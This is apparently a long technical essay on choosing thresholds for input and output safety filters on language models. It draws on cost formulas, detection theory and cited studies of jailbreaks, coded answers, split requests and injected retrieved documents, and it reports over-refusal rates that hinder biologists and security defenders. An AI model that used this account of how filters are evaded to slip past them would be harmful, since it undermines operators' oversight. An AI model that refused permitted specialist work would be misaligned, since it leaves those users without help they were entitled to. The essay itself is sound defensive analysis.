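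Because the miss rates multiply, the operator should compare proportional changes in them. Cutting m_out from 10% to 5% halves the harm, while cutting m_in from 30% to 25% reduces it by a sixth. At the best split, moving a small amount of the budget from one filter to the other raises one miss rate by the same proportion as it lowers the other. Correlation between the filters' errors changes this calculation, because a stricter threshold helps little if it mostly catches what the other filter would have stopped.

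The simplest way to divide the budget is equally. *Distributed Detection in Sensor Networks with Limited Range Multi-Modal Sensors* (2008) describes this approach, called the Bonferroni procedure, for a network of m sensors, each of which gets 1/m of the permitted false-alarm probability. Two filters sharing 0.7% would get 0.35% each. Their combined false-block rate then stays within 0.7% no matter how much their false blocks overlap, provided each filter meets its own limit on real traffic. But if many of the false blocks overlap, some of the budget goes unused, and an equal split may not catch the most harm.

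Engineers have studied how best to make this split since the 1980s under the name of distributed detection, in which several sensors each send a short message to a centre that makes the final decision. *Decentralized Detection*, by Tsitsiklis, surveys both the version that minimises expected loss and the one that caps false alarms. If the sensors' errors are independent, each sensor should again use a cutoff on its likelihood ratio. But each sensor's best cutoff depends on the others, so the operator has to solve for them together, and even identical sensors sometimes do best with different cutoffs. If the errors are dependent, finding the best rules is computationally intractable in general, even for two sensors. An operator with two finished filters has an easier task, because the scores are fixed and only the two thresholds remain to be chosen. They can try pairs of thresholds on labelled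 exchanges and count the whole system's errors. That count includes the effect of any overlap, so they don't need to estimate ρ.

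## Why a miss can cost more at the output than at the input

The cost rule for a single filter assumes that whatever the filter passes reaches the user. This is true of the output filter, but when the input filter misses a harmful prompt, the model may still refuse it or the output filter may block the response. A miss at the input therefore costs less on average than a miss at the output, which is the main argument for a stricter output threshold. But being last does not by itself justify a stricter threshold, because the right threshold also depends on the traffic each filter sees, and the two filters see different traffic.

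### What one miss costs

When the input filter passes a harmful prompt, the model answers it with probability r, and the output filter misses the answer with probability m_out. The harm occurs only if both happen, so the expected cost of the input filter's miss is r × m_out × C_H, where C_H is the cost of the harm. When the output filter passes a harmful response, the cost is the full C_H.

Suppose one harmful response is as bad as 1,000 false blocks, the model answers 20% of the harmful requests that reach it, and the output filter misses 10% of harmful responses. A harmful request that the input filter misses is then as bad, on average, as 0.2 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 20 false blocks, while a harmful response that the output filter misses is as bad as 1,000.

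The cutoffs come from the same comparison as in the single-filter case. If a prompt with a given score has probability p of being harmful, passing it costs p × r × m_out × C_H and blocking it costs (1 − p) × C_B. The input filter should therefore block when p is at least

C_B / (C_B + r × m_out × C_H)

For the output filter, p is the probability that the response is harmful, and the cutoff is the familiar

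C_B / (C_B + C_H)

In the example these are 1/21, or about 0.048, and 1/1,001, or about 0.001. The input filter should pass a prompt that has a 4% chance of being harmful, while the output filter should block a response that has a 0.2% chance. (The input formula ignores the small chance that the output filter would wrongly block a harmless exchange anyway. With false-block rates around 1% or less, this hardly changes the cutoff.)

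Developers use a version of this argument when they pick thresholds. indepth.dev's *Building Model Armor*, a tutorial on building a filter pipeline like Google's, runs the same toxicity classifier on prompts and responses. It blocks prompts that score 0.85 or more and sends those from 0.50 to 0.85 to a language model for a second check. Responses get no second check, so the pipeline blocks every response that scores 0.40 or more. The tutorial's reason is that harm leaves the system at the output, but it gives no measurements to support these values.

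The tutorial also argues that wrongly blocking a response does less harm than delivering a harmful one, because the user can rephrase. But a user whose prompt is blocked can rephrase too, so this is a reason to be strict at both filters. The case for separate thresholds therefore depends on what happens after each filter.

### The output filter sees cleaner traffic

Each cutoff applies to the probability of harm in the traffic its filter receives. Suppose a million requests include 1,000 harmful prompts, the input filter misses 300 of them (30%), and the model answers 60 of those. Of the nearly one million responses that reach the output filter, 60 are harmful, or about 1 in 17,000. Harm is therefore about 17 times rarer among the responses than among the prompts.

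The same evidence therefore implies a lower chance of harm at the output than at the input. Suppose a score has a likelihood ratio of 10. A prompt with that score has about a 1% chance of being harmful, and a response has a 0.06% chance. Each chance is below the cutoff for its filter, so both filters should let the item through, even though the output cutoff is 48 times lower.

When we convert the two cutoffs into likelihood ratios, the input filter should block at about 50 and the output filter at about 17. The output filter still requires less evidence to block, but the difference is only a factor of three.

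In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) tested a pipeline that shows this thinning. They scored both prompts and responses with Jev, a model that returns a probability for a question the developer writes. Of their 970 test prompts, 74% were labeled harmful, but only 46% of the 79 responses that the output filter reviewed came from such prompts. Of the 662 prompts blocked at the input, 1 was benign, while 6 of the 13 responses blocked at the output were answers to benign prompts. The output filter reviewed only responses to prompts with middling scores, so the differences would not be the same size for a filter that reads every response.

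### Both cutoffs from the total cost

The two cutoffs can also be derived together. If the filters err independently and their false-block rates are small, the expected cost per request is

π × r × m_in × m_out × C_H + (1 − π) × (f_in + f_out) × C_B

Hold t_out fixed. As with a single filter, setting the derivative of the total cost to zero gives the likelihood ratio at the best t_in:

Λ_in = (C_B / C_H) × (1 − π) / π × 1 / (r × m_out)

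Doing the same for t_out, with t_in fixed, gives

Λ_out = (C_B / C_H) × (1 − π) / π × 1 / (r × m_in)

Each is the single-filter rule with one extra factor. For the input filter, the factor reflects the safeguards that come after it. For the output filter, it reflects how much harm the earlier safeguards have already removed. Dividing one formula by the other leaves

Λ_in / Λ_out = m_in / m_out

The costs, the base rate and the compliance rate all cancel, and swapping the two filters leaves the expected cost unchanged, so it gives no reason to favour either position. A filter's block prevents harm only when the other filter would have missed the same exchange, so the less accurate filter can be lenient.

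In the next table, r is still 20%, the base rate is still 1 in 1,000, and a harmful response still counts as 1,000 times as bad as a false block.

| m_in | m_out | Input cutoff (probability) | Output cutoff (probability) | Input cutoff (likelihood ratio) | Output cutoff (likelihood ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 0.048 | 0.001 | 50 | 17 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.024 | 0.001 | 25 | 25 |
| 10% | 30% | 0.016 | 0.001 | 17 | 50 |

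The probability cutoff is much lower at the output in every row. But in the last row, the output filter should require three times as much evidence as the input filter before blocking. Harmful responses are so rare in that case, about 1 in 50,000, that few responses reach even a 0.1% chance of being harmful. The output filter can therefore have a lower probability cutoff and still block less often.

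A classifier gives a text the same raw score whatever traffic it comes from, so setting a threshold on that score amounts to choosing a likelihood ratio. If a developer calibrated both filters on test sets with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, the best thresholds in the first row of the table would be about 0.98 at the input and 0.94 at the output. In the last row, they would be reversed, with 0.94 at the input and 0.98 at the output. An operator who was told that the output cutoff should be about 50 times lower, and applied that to the raw scores, would block far too much.

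The ratio m_in / m_out also applies when an operator caps the system's false blocks instead of minimising cost, because the best way to divide the allowed false blocks between the filters meets the same condition. The operator can then work out how the two thresholds should relate without knowing C_H, the base rate or r.

### Solving for the two thresholds together

Each miss rate in these formulas depends on that filter's threshold. A stricter t_out lowers m_out, which makes a looser t_in the better choice. The looser t_in raises m_in, which calls for an even stricter t_out. The operator therefore has to solve for the two thresholds together, as in distributed detection.

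One way is to alternate. The operator starts with any t_out, finds the best t_in for it, then the best t_out for that t_in, and repeats until neither moves. Suppose that each filter's scores follow bell curves of equal width, one for harmless and one for harmful content. The centres of the two curves are three standard deviations apart for the input filter and four for the output filter, so the output filter separates the two kinds of content better. With the same costs, base rate and compliance rate as before, the procedure settles here:

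| Filter | Miss rate | False-block rate | Likelihood ratio at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input (weaker) | 45% | 0.20% | 62 |
| Output (stronger) | 8% | 0.46% | 11 |

The stronger filter does most of the blocking and makes more than twice as many false blocks as the weaker one. If the input filter were stronger, the two rows would swap. If the filters were equally strong, each with harmful and harmless scores three standard deviations apart, both cutoffs would be at a likelihood ratio of about 17.

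This example has only one solution, but others can have several. *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors* (Viswanathan and Varshney, 1997) advises comparing all the local solutions and choosing the best. Tsitsiklis warns that even when neither threshold can be improved alone, a small change to both at once might still improve the result. Searching over pairs of thresholds avoids this problem.

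### What the formulas assume

The most important assumption is that the two filters' errors are independent within each class. Among harmful exchanges, a miss by the input filter must not make a miss by the output filter more likely, and the same applies to false blocks among harmless exchanges. The result about likelihood-ratio cutoffs in distributed detection depends on this assumption. Tsitsiklis notes that the result also holds when the designer fixes the rule for combining verdicts in advance, such as letting either filter block. According to *Decentralized Detection with Many Sensors* (2025), most studies in the field still assume independence and optimise each detector with the others held fixed.

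If the two filters are not independent, the best threshold for one depends on what the other saw. *Distributed Detection and Estimation in Wireless Sensor Networks* (2013) derives this for two sensors. The cutoff for the first sensor's evidence includes the probability of the second sensor's observation given the first's, so a single fixed cutoff is only an approximation.

Input and output filters built on language models share some causes of error. One is retrieved text, which many chatbots add to a conversation for the model to use. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle* (2025), adding five retrieved documents to harmless queries changed input filters' verdicts in about 14% of cases on average and had a similar effect on output filters. Harmless encyclopedia articles made "safe" verdicts more likely, which reduced false blocks but also caused filters to miss unsafe content. If both filters receive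 the same documents, both may miss the same unsafe exchange.

The formula usually underestimates the cost of an input miss, because when the two filters' misses overlap, the output filter catches less of what gets past the input filter. In the layer-by-layer test by Sharma and colleagues, the output filter missed about 25% of the attacks that had passed the input filter. Using 25% instead of 10% in the running example raises the cost of an input miss from 20 false blocks to 50 and lowers the likelihood ratio at which the input filter should block from 50 to 20. Strictly, the calculation should use the output filter's miss rate on harmful prompts that score right at t_in, since a small change in the threshold affects only those.

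The formulas also treat r as the same for every harmful prompt, but Karne's results suggest that it varies with wording. Gemma answered about 2% of harmful requests when they were worded bluntly and 53% of the same requests when they were worded indirectly. If the output filter misses 10% of the answers, the input threshold should be about 0.35 for the blunt requests and about 0.019 for the indirect ones. A threshold based on an average r is too strict for blunt requests, which the model would usually refuse anyway, and too loose for indirect ones.

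### When the input filter should be stricter

The plainest reason to set the stricter cutoff at the input is a weak output filter. In the tutorial from indepth.dev, for example, the toxicity classifier checks only the first 512 characters of a text. That may be enough for most prompts, but a long answer could turn harmful well after that point. The system also uses a language model to settle doubtful cases at the input but not at the output. By the formulas above, such a system may well need its stricter cutoff at the input, although the tutorial recommends the opposite.

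An output filter that reads only the response is also weak against coded answers. Cunningham and colleagues compared a pair of separate input and output filters with a single exchange classifier. They set the thresholds of both systems to refuse 0.1% of a collection of ordinary chats, and counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. Testers found 13 such attacks on the pair of filters in 695,000 queries and 2 on the exchange classifier in 226,000, roughly half the rate. Two cases are too few for a precise comparison. The systems also guarded different models, though the researchers doubt that this affected the result much.

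Prompts written to defeat the output filter can reverse the order of the two cutoffs, because both r and m_out are high for these prompts. Without filters, the model that Sharma and colleagues tested refused only 14% of jailbreak attempts, so r could be as high as 0.86. Suppose the output filter misses 90% of the coded answers. A miss at the input is then as bad as 774 false blocks instead of 20, and the input cutoff on the probability of harm falls from 0.048 to 0.0013, almost as low as the output cutoff. If the input filter still misses 30% and the base rate is unchanged, blocking requires a likelihood ratio of 1.3 at the input and 3.9 at the output, so the input filter should now block on less evidence than the output filter.

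Coded answers also tend to be worse answers, which lowers C_H and partly offsets this. When Cunningham and colleagues ran two obfuscation attacks on a set of hard science questions, the model's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. The researchers find this only partly reassuring, because the wide gap between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find others that preserve more of the model's ability.

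False blocks can also do more harm at the output. A user whose prompt is blocked learns at once that they need to rephrase, but one whose answer stops halfway has already waited for it and may have started to rely on it. Sharma and colleagues' output filter cannot reverse a decision to stop the stream, so one mistaken score ends the answer. A filter that scores every token also has many chances to make that mistake. Cunningham and colleagues smoothed their probe's scores over neighbouring tokens during training because a single stray high score could otherwise flag a whole sequence.

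If false blocks at the input and output have different costs, each formula uses its own C_B. In the running example, a false block at the output would have to cost three times as much as one at the input for the two likelihood ratios to be equal, at about 50. If it costs more than that, the input filter should be the stricter one. No study cited here measures this difference in cost, but a factor of three seems plausible when the filter stops a long answer near its end.

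Saving computation is a weaker reason to lower the input cutoff. Each correct block at the input avoids generating a response, but if 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, blocking every harmful request avoids only 0.1% of model runs. In the running example, an input miss is already as bad as 20 false blocks, and the computation for one more response adds almost nothing to that. Computation matters more for mild harms. If a harmful response is only as bad as 10 false blocks, an input miss is as bad as 0.2 of a false block. Counting the model run as another 0.1 of a false block would lower the input cutoff from 0.83 to 0.77.

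### When the output filter should be stricter

Many prompts sound dangerous but have harmless answers. In Cognetti and Krishnamachari's test, the question "What is suicide?" scored 0.59 as a prompt, above the 0.50 cutoff they used for input filtering alone, while the model's answer scored 0.03. Where such prompts are common, an input filter can catch most harmful requests only by blocking many harmless ones, so its miss rate, m_in, is high at any tolerable false-block rate. A high m_in makes a stricter output threshold worthwhile. Li and Zhan account for the difference between prompts and answers by labeling a training exchange unsafe only if the model gave the harmful answer.

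Reading the answer does not always help, though. A question about staging a massacre for a TV show scored 0.41 and its answer scored 0.64, so the output filter blocked a harmless exchange that the input filter would have passed. A question about choking an opponent in judo scored 0.88 and its answer scored 0.80. This output filter scored the answer without the prompt, and an answer about choking someone may look worse without the word "judo" in the question. An operator should therefore check that the output filter is more accurate than the input filter on ambiguous topics before making it the stricter one.

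Harmful answers to innocent-looking prompts are a stronger reason, because no choice of t_in can prevent them. indepth.dev lists three ways in which they arise:

- instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document the model retrieves
- manipulation spread over several turns of a conversation
- a model that makes up something dangerous

Attackers can also split a harmful request into pieces that look harmless and have the model reassemble them in its answer. Cunningham and colleagues found that such attacks often become detectable only once the model starts to respond.

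These cases add to the harmful responses that the output filter has to find. If 1 in 20,000 harmless requests leads to a harmful response, a million requests produce about 50 harmful responses on top of the 60 that come from harmful prompts. The likelihood ratio at which the output filter should block then falls from 17 to about 9, while the input filter's stays at 50. This advantage of the output position does not cancel out, unlike the harm from a single miss.

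Some outputs are actions that nobody can undo, such as a payment or a deleted file. Irreversibility raises C_H, the cost of a harmful response. Because C_H appears in both formulas, both filters should become stricter by the same factor. If C_H doubles, the cutoffs in the running example fall from 50 to 25 at the input and from 17 to about 8 at the output. indepth.dev calls the output "the less-reversible side" and treats this as a reason to block whenever its classifier is unsure, but irreversibility is also a reason to make the input filter stricter.

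The output filter has an advantage here because it can read the whole proposed action before anything happens, whereas a filter on streamed text has to judge an unfinished answer. If the application holds a payment until the output filter has read the full instruction, m_out should be lower at the same false-block rate. The stricter threshold then belongs at the output because that filter is more accurate.

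## How the costs of a harmful response and of a false block are estimated

In the running example, one harmful response was treated as being as bad as 1,000 false blocks, without any evidence for that figure. To replace it with an estimate, an operator needs values for the cost of a harmful response (C_H) and the cost of a false block (C_B). C_H is much harder to estimate because almost nobody has observed what happens after a filter lets a harmful response through.

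### What goes into the cost of a harmful response

Most harmful responses lead to no harm. The person may only be curious, may give up, or may already have the same information from somewhere else. C_H is therefore an expected cost, which is easier to estimate in parts:

C_H = q × s × (u − 1) × D

Here q is the chance that the person who asked makes a serious attempt to cause harm, and s is the chance that such an attempt succeeds using only other sources. The response multiplies s by u, so its uplift, the increase in the chance of success, is s × (u − 1). D is the damage if the attempt succeeds.

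In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) use a similar calculation for a whole AI system over a year. They multiply the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtract the equivalent product for a world without AI. Dividing the result by the number of harmful responses the system delivers in a year would give an average C_H.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) distinguishes three ways AI can add to the harm from cyberattacks. It may make an attack more likely to work, lead attackers to launch more attacks, or let them reach richer and better-defended victims. The formula above covers only the first. If a response leads someone to attack who would not otherwise have tried, the operator should count the harm from the whole attempt, s × u × D, and not just the part due to a higher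 chance of success.

It is easy to count intent twice, once in the filter's probability p and again in q. The rules that Sharma and colleagues wrote for their chemical-weapons filters restrict any conversation about producing listed chemicals, whoever is asking. A "harmful" label under these rules describes only the content, so q belongs in C_H. If the labellers had marked only malicious requests as harmful, p would already include intent, and q would cover only the chance that a malicious person goes on to act.

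The "other sources" behind s include other companies' models. For *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 15 biology requests that any well-aligned model should refuse and sent each one five times to 19 models. Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused one of the 75 attempts. The test counted refusals and did not check the quality of the answers, but a person blocked by one chatbot can clearly turn to another. A miss by a filter on an equally capable model then adds little harm. If every developer reasoned this way, though, each could point to the others' weak safeguards and treat its own misses as nearly harmless. Anterola and colleagues worry about such a race to the bottom and propose common minimum thresholds to prevent it.

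### A low and a high estimate

The next table applies the formula to a response that would help someone make a weapon capable of mass harm. The numbers are invented, except the lower damage figure, which matches a legal definition. According to Anterola and colleagues, California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act, two laws on advanced AI, define a catastrophic risk as one that contributes to more than $1 billion in damage or to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people.

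| Factor | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| The requester makes a serious attempt (q) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| An attempt succeeds without the response (s) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| The response raises that chance by (u − 1) | 10% | 100% |
| Damage from a success (D) | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| **C_H** | **$1** | **$1 million** |
| **Cutoff if a false block costs $1** | **0.5** | **0.000001** |

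Each factor differs by at most a hundredfold between the two cases, but the cutoff differs by a factor of 500,000. In the low case, blocking may not make sense, because nearly everyone who asks is legitimate and blocking the content harms them about as much as it protects everyone else.

Taking the lowest or highest value of every factor at once exaggerates the uncertainty. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) instead has experts give a range for each factor and then draws many random combinations from those ranges. If each range in the table is a 90% interval on a logarithmic scale and the errors are independent, the 90% interval for C_H runs from about $26 to $38,000, with a median of $1,000. This interval is much narrower than the range from combining the extremes, but its upper end is still more than 1,000 times its lower end.

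The cost rule weighs expected costs, so it requires the mean of C_H rather than the median. A few very costly possibilities raise the mean to about $12,000. An operator who used their "most likely" figure for each factor would set the threshold too loosely.

Cost estimates are wide even for cybercrime, which is probably the best-documented case. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that it costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, while losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only $16.6 billion. Anterola and colleagues' figures for how AI changes the number and success of attacks are illustrative assumptions, and they find the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support any number. An operator can still use a rough estimate to choose between two settings if it falls clearly on one side of their break-even ratio.

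### When an attacker needs many answers

Assigning the same amount of harm to each harmful response the filter misses makes sense for an insult or a phishing email, where one response does the damage. But making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice may need help with most of them. Sharma and colleagues illustrate the difference with a simple model of a process in which all N steps must succeed.

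They assume that a person completes a step 95% of the time with an answer as detailed as an unguarded model would give, 50% of the time with half that detail, and 5% of the time otherwise. With the filters in place, they assume that an attacker has a 60% chance of a fully detailed answer at each step and a 40% chance of a half-detailed one. The chance of completing a step is then

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77

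compared with 0.95 for an unguarded model. The gap grows quickly with the number of steps.

| Steps | Success without filters | Success with filters | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 27% | 3-fold |
| 10 | 60% | 7% | 8-fold |
| 20 | 36% | 0.5% | 67-fold |
| 50 | 7.7% | 1 in 470,000 | 36,000-fold |

The paper rounds the last figure to five orders of magnitude.

The 60/40 mix comes from the best performer in a programme that paid outsiders to break an early version of the system. Sharma and colleagues think it overstates what attackers could do, because participants got feedback on which questions they had answered, the automated grading was imperfect, and the figures describe one person out of more than a hundred. No participant got answers as detailed as an unguarded model's to more than six of the ten test questions.

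They also stress that the model is only an illustration. Real steps depend on each other and vary in difficulty, success rates do not come in three sizes, and people can often recover from a bad answer by asking again. Small changes in these assumptions matter a great deal:

- If a half-detailed answer is enough 80% of the time instead of 50%, the filters reduce success over 50 steps by a factor of 26, not 36,000.
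- If the attacker can try each question three times and recognise the best answer, the reduction is about fivefold.
- If the attacker has a 60% chance of finding one jailbreak that works on every step, and otherwise gets half the detail throughout, the reduction is only 1.7-fold.

The last case describes a universal jailbreak. The filters let through fully detailed answers at the same average rate as before, but these failures now occur together, and nearly all the protection disappears.

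Retries take the attacker time, so *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) makes the chance of success depend on how long a person spends on an attempt, and compares the risk with and without the AI assistant. If getting past the safeguards takes more time than the answers save, the assistant provides no uplift.

The N-step model does not include a comparison between people who have an AI model's help and people who use only other sources. At a 5% chance of completing each step, a person who gets no useful answers from the AI model would complete all 50 steps about once in 10^65 attempts. That estimate ignores textbooks, colleagues and the rest of the internet. The calculation can illustrate how much filters reduce the AI model's help, but not how much that help was worth without filters.

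### Why misses do not simply add up

The cost formulas in earlier sections assign the same cost, C_H, to every miss. But in the 50-step model, the harm from a miss depends on how many fully detailed answers the attacker already has, because each one that replaces a half-detailed answer multiplies the chance of success by 1.9. With $1 billion of damage at stake, the first such answer adds less than a millionth of a dollar to the expected damage, and the fiftieth adds about $36 million.

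A modest improvement in a filter can therefore be worth much more than the earlier formulas would give. If the share of fully detailed answers falls from 60% to 50%, harm falls by a sixth with a constant C_H, but the chance of finishing falls twentyfold in the 50-step model.

For harms that take many steps, an operator would do better to estimate the harm from a reliable jailbreak than from a single leaked answer. The useful measurement is the share of a domain's questions that one jailbreak can get answered in detail. A threshold that lets through scattered answers may be acceptable if no single jailbreak gets most of them, and a filter with a lower average miss rate could be worse if the same jailbreak causes all its misses.

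### What a laboratory trial measured

The best direct evidence on uplift comes from a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks in a working laboratory to attempt five tasks that together model how someone would build a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet without AI tools. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety classifiers turned off, so the trial measured roughly the uplift that a filter would have been meant to prevent.

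The main test was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI models and 55.3% without, though this difference could also be chance. People with AI models got further on average, and more of them than of the other group completed each of 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

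Because so few people finished, the researchers also pooled the results of all five tasks after the fact. They estimate that AI models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. In the formula for C_H, u − 1 would then be about 0.4, with a range from −0.26 to 1.62. That range includes both the 10% in the low case and the 100% in the high case, so the trial's results are consistent with either.

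The study does help in estimating s. Only 6.6% of the internet group finished the core tasks, even though the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into one continuous process. A novice attacker would have to make a complete weapon without that help, so the high case's 1 in 100 chance of success looks high.

The result does not prove that misses do little harm. So few people finished the trial that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core tasks. A modest effect on each task could also matter over a long process. If a 1.4-fold gain multiplied over ten tasks in a row, the total gain would be about 29-fold. The only sequence of tasks in the trial showed no such gain, but just nine people completed it.

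The models are also more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate because the models and people's skill with them are changing, and there appears to be no comparable trial of models from 2026. The result also doesn't cover trained biologists, who can spot a wrong answer and may gain more. None of these studies measures q, the share of people who would act on a dangerous answer.

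### What a false block costs

Most false blocks are a small nuisance. If a user loses two minutes rephrasing a question and their time is worth $30 an hour, the block costs them $1. C_B should count losses to users, not the operator's lost revenue, because C_H counts damage to the public. If 1 in 200 wrongly blocked users cancels a subscription worth $200 to the company, the company loses an average of $1 per false block, but a user who moves to an equally good rival loses very little.

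In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people judged chatbot responses while playing someone with either harmless or harmful motives. Flat refusals reduced satisfaction and willingness to use the chatbot again the most. Partial answers, which gave general information without actionable detail, reduced them less than half as much.

This suggests that an operator could lower C_B by changing what the user sees after a block. For small cutoffs, halving C_B roughly halves the cutoff, so lowering C_B would justify a stricter threshold. However, the real reduction in C_B may be smaller than it appears, because the partial answers in the experiment were deliberately vague and never said they were incomplete. A user who needed the missing detail for their work would lose as much as before, and might not realise that a filter was the reason.

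In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people a series of 18 exchanges with an AI system. People were less satisfied with refusals than with wrong answers, even though they recognised the wrong answers as less accurate. Explaining a refusal helped when refusals were rare, but made no significant difference when they were frequent. Yet people's overall rating of the system did not differ significantly between versions that refused often, occasionally or never.

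The refusals in that study were due to a lack of knowledge, and people may react differently when a chatbot treats them as possible criminals. Still, the result suggests that a user can strongly dislike a refusal without giving up on the product. Neither experiment tracked whether people stopped using a product, so the cost of abandoned use remains a guess.

### Who pays for false blocks

False blocks do more harm to people whose legitimate work resembles what the filter is designed to block. Weidener and colleagues tested models on requests for help with designing proteins, and refusal rates for requests about ordinary human proteins ranged from 0% to 91.5% depending on the model. Anthropic's models refused about 10% of these requests when the task was predicting a protein's structure and 84% when it was designing an enzyme. A biologist goes without an answer whether the model refuses or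 a filter blocks the request, and the study does not separate the two.

Many such researchers now use a language model to run a chain of software tools, and a refusal at any step can stop the whole chain. Under the N-step model, if a filter wrongly blocks 0.2% of steps, independently, about 10% of legitimate 50-step jobs will fail, and if it wrongly blocks 1%, about 39% will fail.

Security staff have a similar problem, because they have to discuss attacks to stop them. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,390 requests from a competition in which students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The three models, all from 2024, refused or gave limited help on 12.2% of all requests and 43.8% of those about making systems harder to attack. They refused more often when a request mentioned being authorised. A refusal during a real attack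 could do far more harm than a two-minute delay.

Chemists and doctors who ask about toxic doses probably face the same difficulty, although none of these studies measured it.

Because of this concentration, an operator should average C_B over the requests that the filter wrongly blocks, rather than over all harmless requests. Suppose 1% of harmless requests come from specialists, who lose $50 from each false block, while everyone else loses $1. The average over all harmless requests is about $1.50. If the filter wrongly blocks 30% of the specialists' requests and 0.1% of the others, three quarters of the false blocks fall on specialists, and the average cost of a false block is about $38. If a harmful response costs $1,000, using $38 instead of $1.50 raises the cutoff from 0.0015 to 0.037.

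### If one miss could be a catastrophe

One possible objection is that this approach fails when the worst outcome is bad enough. If a leaked answer could lead to a pandemic that does $10 trillion in damage, and a false block costs $1, the cutoff would seem to be 1 in 10 trillion, and the filter would have to block everything.

That calculation uses D where it should use C_H. Suppose 1 in 100,000 people who get such an answer would make a serious attempt, an attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without the answer, and the answer raises that chance by 40%. Then C_H is $400 and the cutoff is about 0.0025. But with the high case's values for q, s and u, C_H would be $1 billion and the cutoff one in a billion. Counting only the added harm therefore answers the objection for someone who thinks successful misuse is very unlikely, but not for someone who believes the high case.

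Refusing can contribute to a catastrophe too. A false block might slow work on a vaccine or leave a hospital's network open to attack. Let h be the amount that one harmful response adds to the chance of catastrophe, and b the amount that one false block adds. As D grows, every other cost becomes negligible and the cutoff approaches

b / (b + h)

which does not depend on D. If b is a thousandth of h, the cutoff never falls below about 0.001, however terrible the outcome. Nobody has measured b, and for a question about a cake recipe it is zero. The argument only has force where protective and dangerous work overlap, but many of the hardest cases for a filter come from those fields. Campbell and colleagues add that attackers can switch to tools that never refuse, while defenders in ordinary organisations have to use the models their employers allow.

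An operator can also use the strictest cutoff only for the category of harm that needs it. The costs in the next table are invented, except that the cost of a harmful response about fraud (C_H) is based partly on real data. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 averaged about $19,000 per complaint, so if 1 in 1,000 harmful responses about fraud leads to one more successful fraud, C_H is $19.

| Category | C_H | C_B | Cutoff |
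|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | $0.50 | $1 | 0.67 |
| Fraud | $19 | $1 | 0.05 |
| Malware | $500 | $20 | 0.04 |
| Dangerous pathogens | $50,000 | $50 | 0.001 |

Malware and fraud end up with nearly the same cutoff because, although a harmful response about malware costs 26 times as much as one about fraud, wrongly blocking security staff is also expensive. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) also weighs harm against benefit. Two of its five properties estimate potential harm, and two estimate the benefit to defenders, including how often legitimate users would make such a request. The fifth, technical complexity, affects both estimates.

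A filter with a cutoff of 0.001 for pathogens can still allow most conversations, including most about biology. If one exchange in a million contains harmful content of this kind, the filter should block only at a likelihood ratio of about 1,000 or more. It would block most conversations only if C_H / C_B were high enough to cancel out the rarity of harm. At a cost ratio of a million and the same base rate, the filter should block even on an uninformative score. But then the expected harm from answering an average request without a filter is as large as the cost of refusing it. An operator who believes that about a topic has good reason to refuse it by default, and should define the topic as narrowly as possible.

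A cutoff of one in a million is also hard to check. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in a million items with a given score are harmful, an operator would have to label about 3 million such items and find none harmful.

An operator can set a risk budget instead of a price. A risk budget is a limit on the total chance of contributing to a catastrophe. Once the system is within that limit, the operator doesn't need to make the threshold stricter and accept more false blocks. Suppose the operator accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance per year and expects 100 serious attempts in that time. Each attempt can then have at most a one in a million chance of success. In the 50-step model, no method of attack may therefore get fully detailed answers to more than about 57% of the questions, a limit that testers can check directly.

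The budget still depends on the same uncertain assumptions as C_H. If a half-detailed answer is enough 80% of the time, an attacker who never gets a fully detailed one has about a 1 in 70,000 chance of success, which is 14 times the limit. The operator would then have to block many half-detailed answers too, and these are harder to distinguish from ordinary teaching material.

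## What filter scores and product settings measure

The cost rule gives a cutoff on the probability of harm, such as 0.001 for responses about dangerous pathogens. But a filter returns a score, and many products offer only settings such as "medium". Before using the cutoff, an operator has to find out how often content with a given score or setting is harmful.

### What a score is

Many filters are guard models, which are language models fine-tuned to answer "safe" or "unsafe". The score is the probability of the word "unsafe", rescaled so that the two words' probabilities add up to 1. It measures how likely the model is to answer "unsafe" rather than "safe", which may not match how often content with that score is harmful. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-Guard a prompt containing only a space, and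 it put the probability of "safe" at 75.5%. When the prompt was just the word "unsafe", that probability fell to 18.2%, although neither prompt contains a request.

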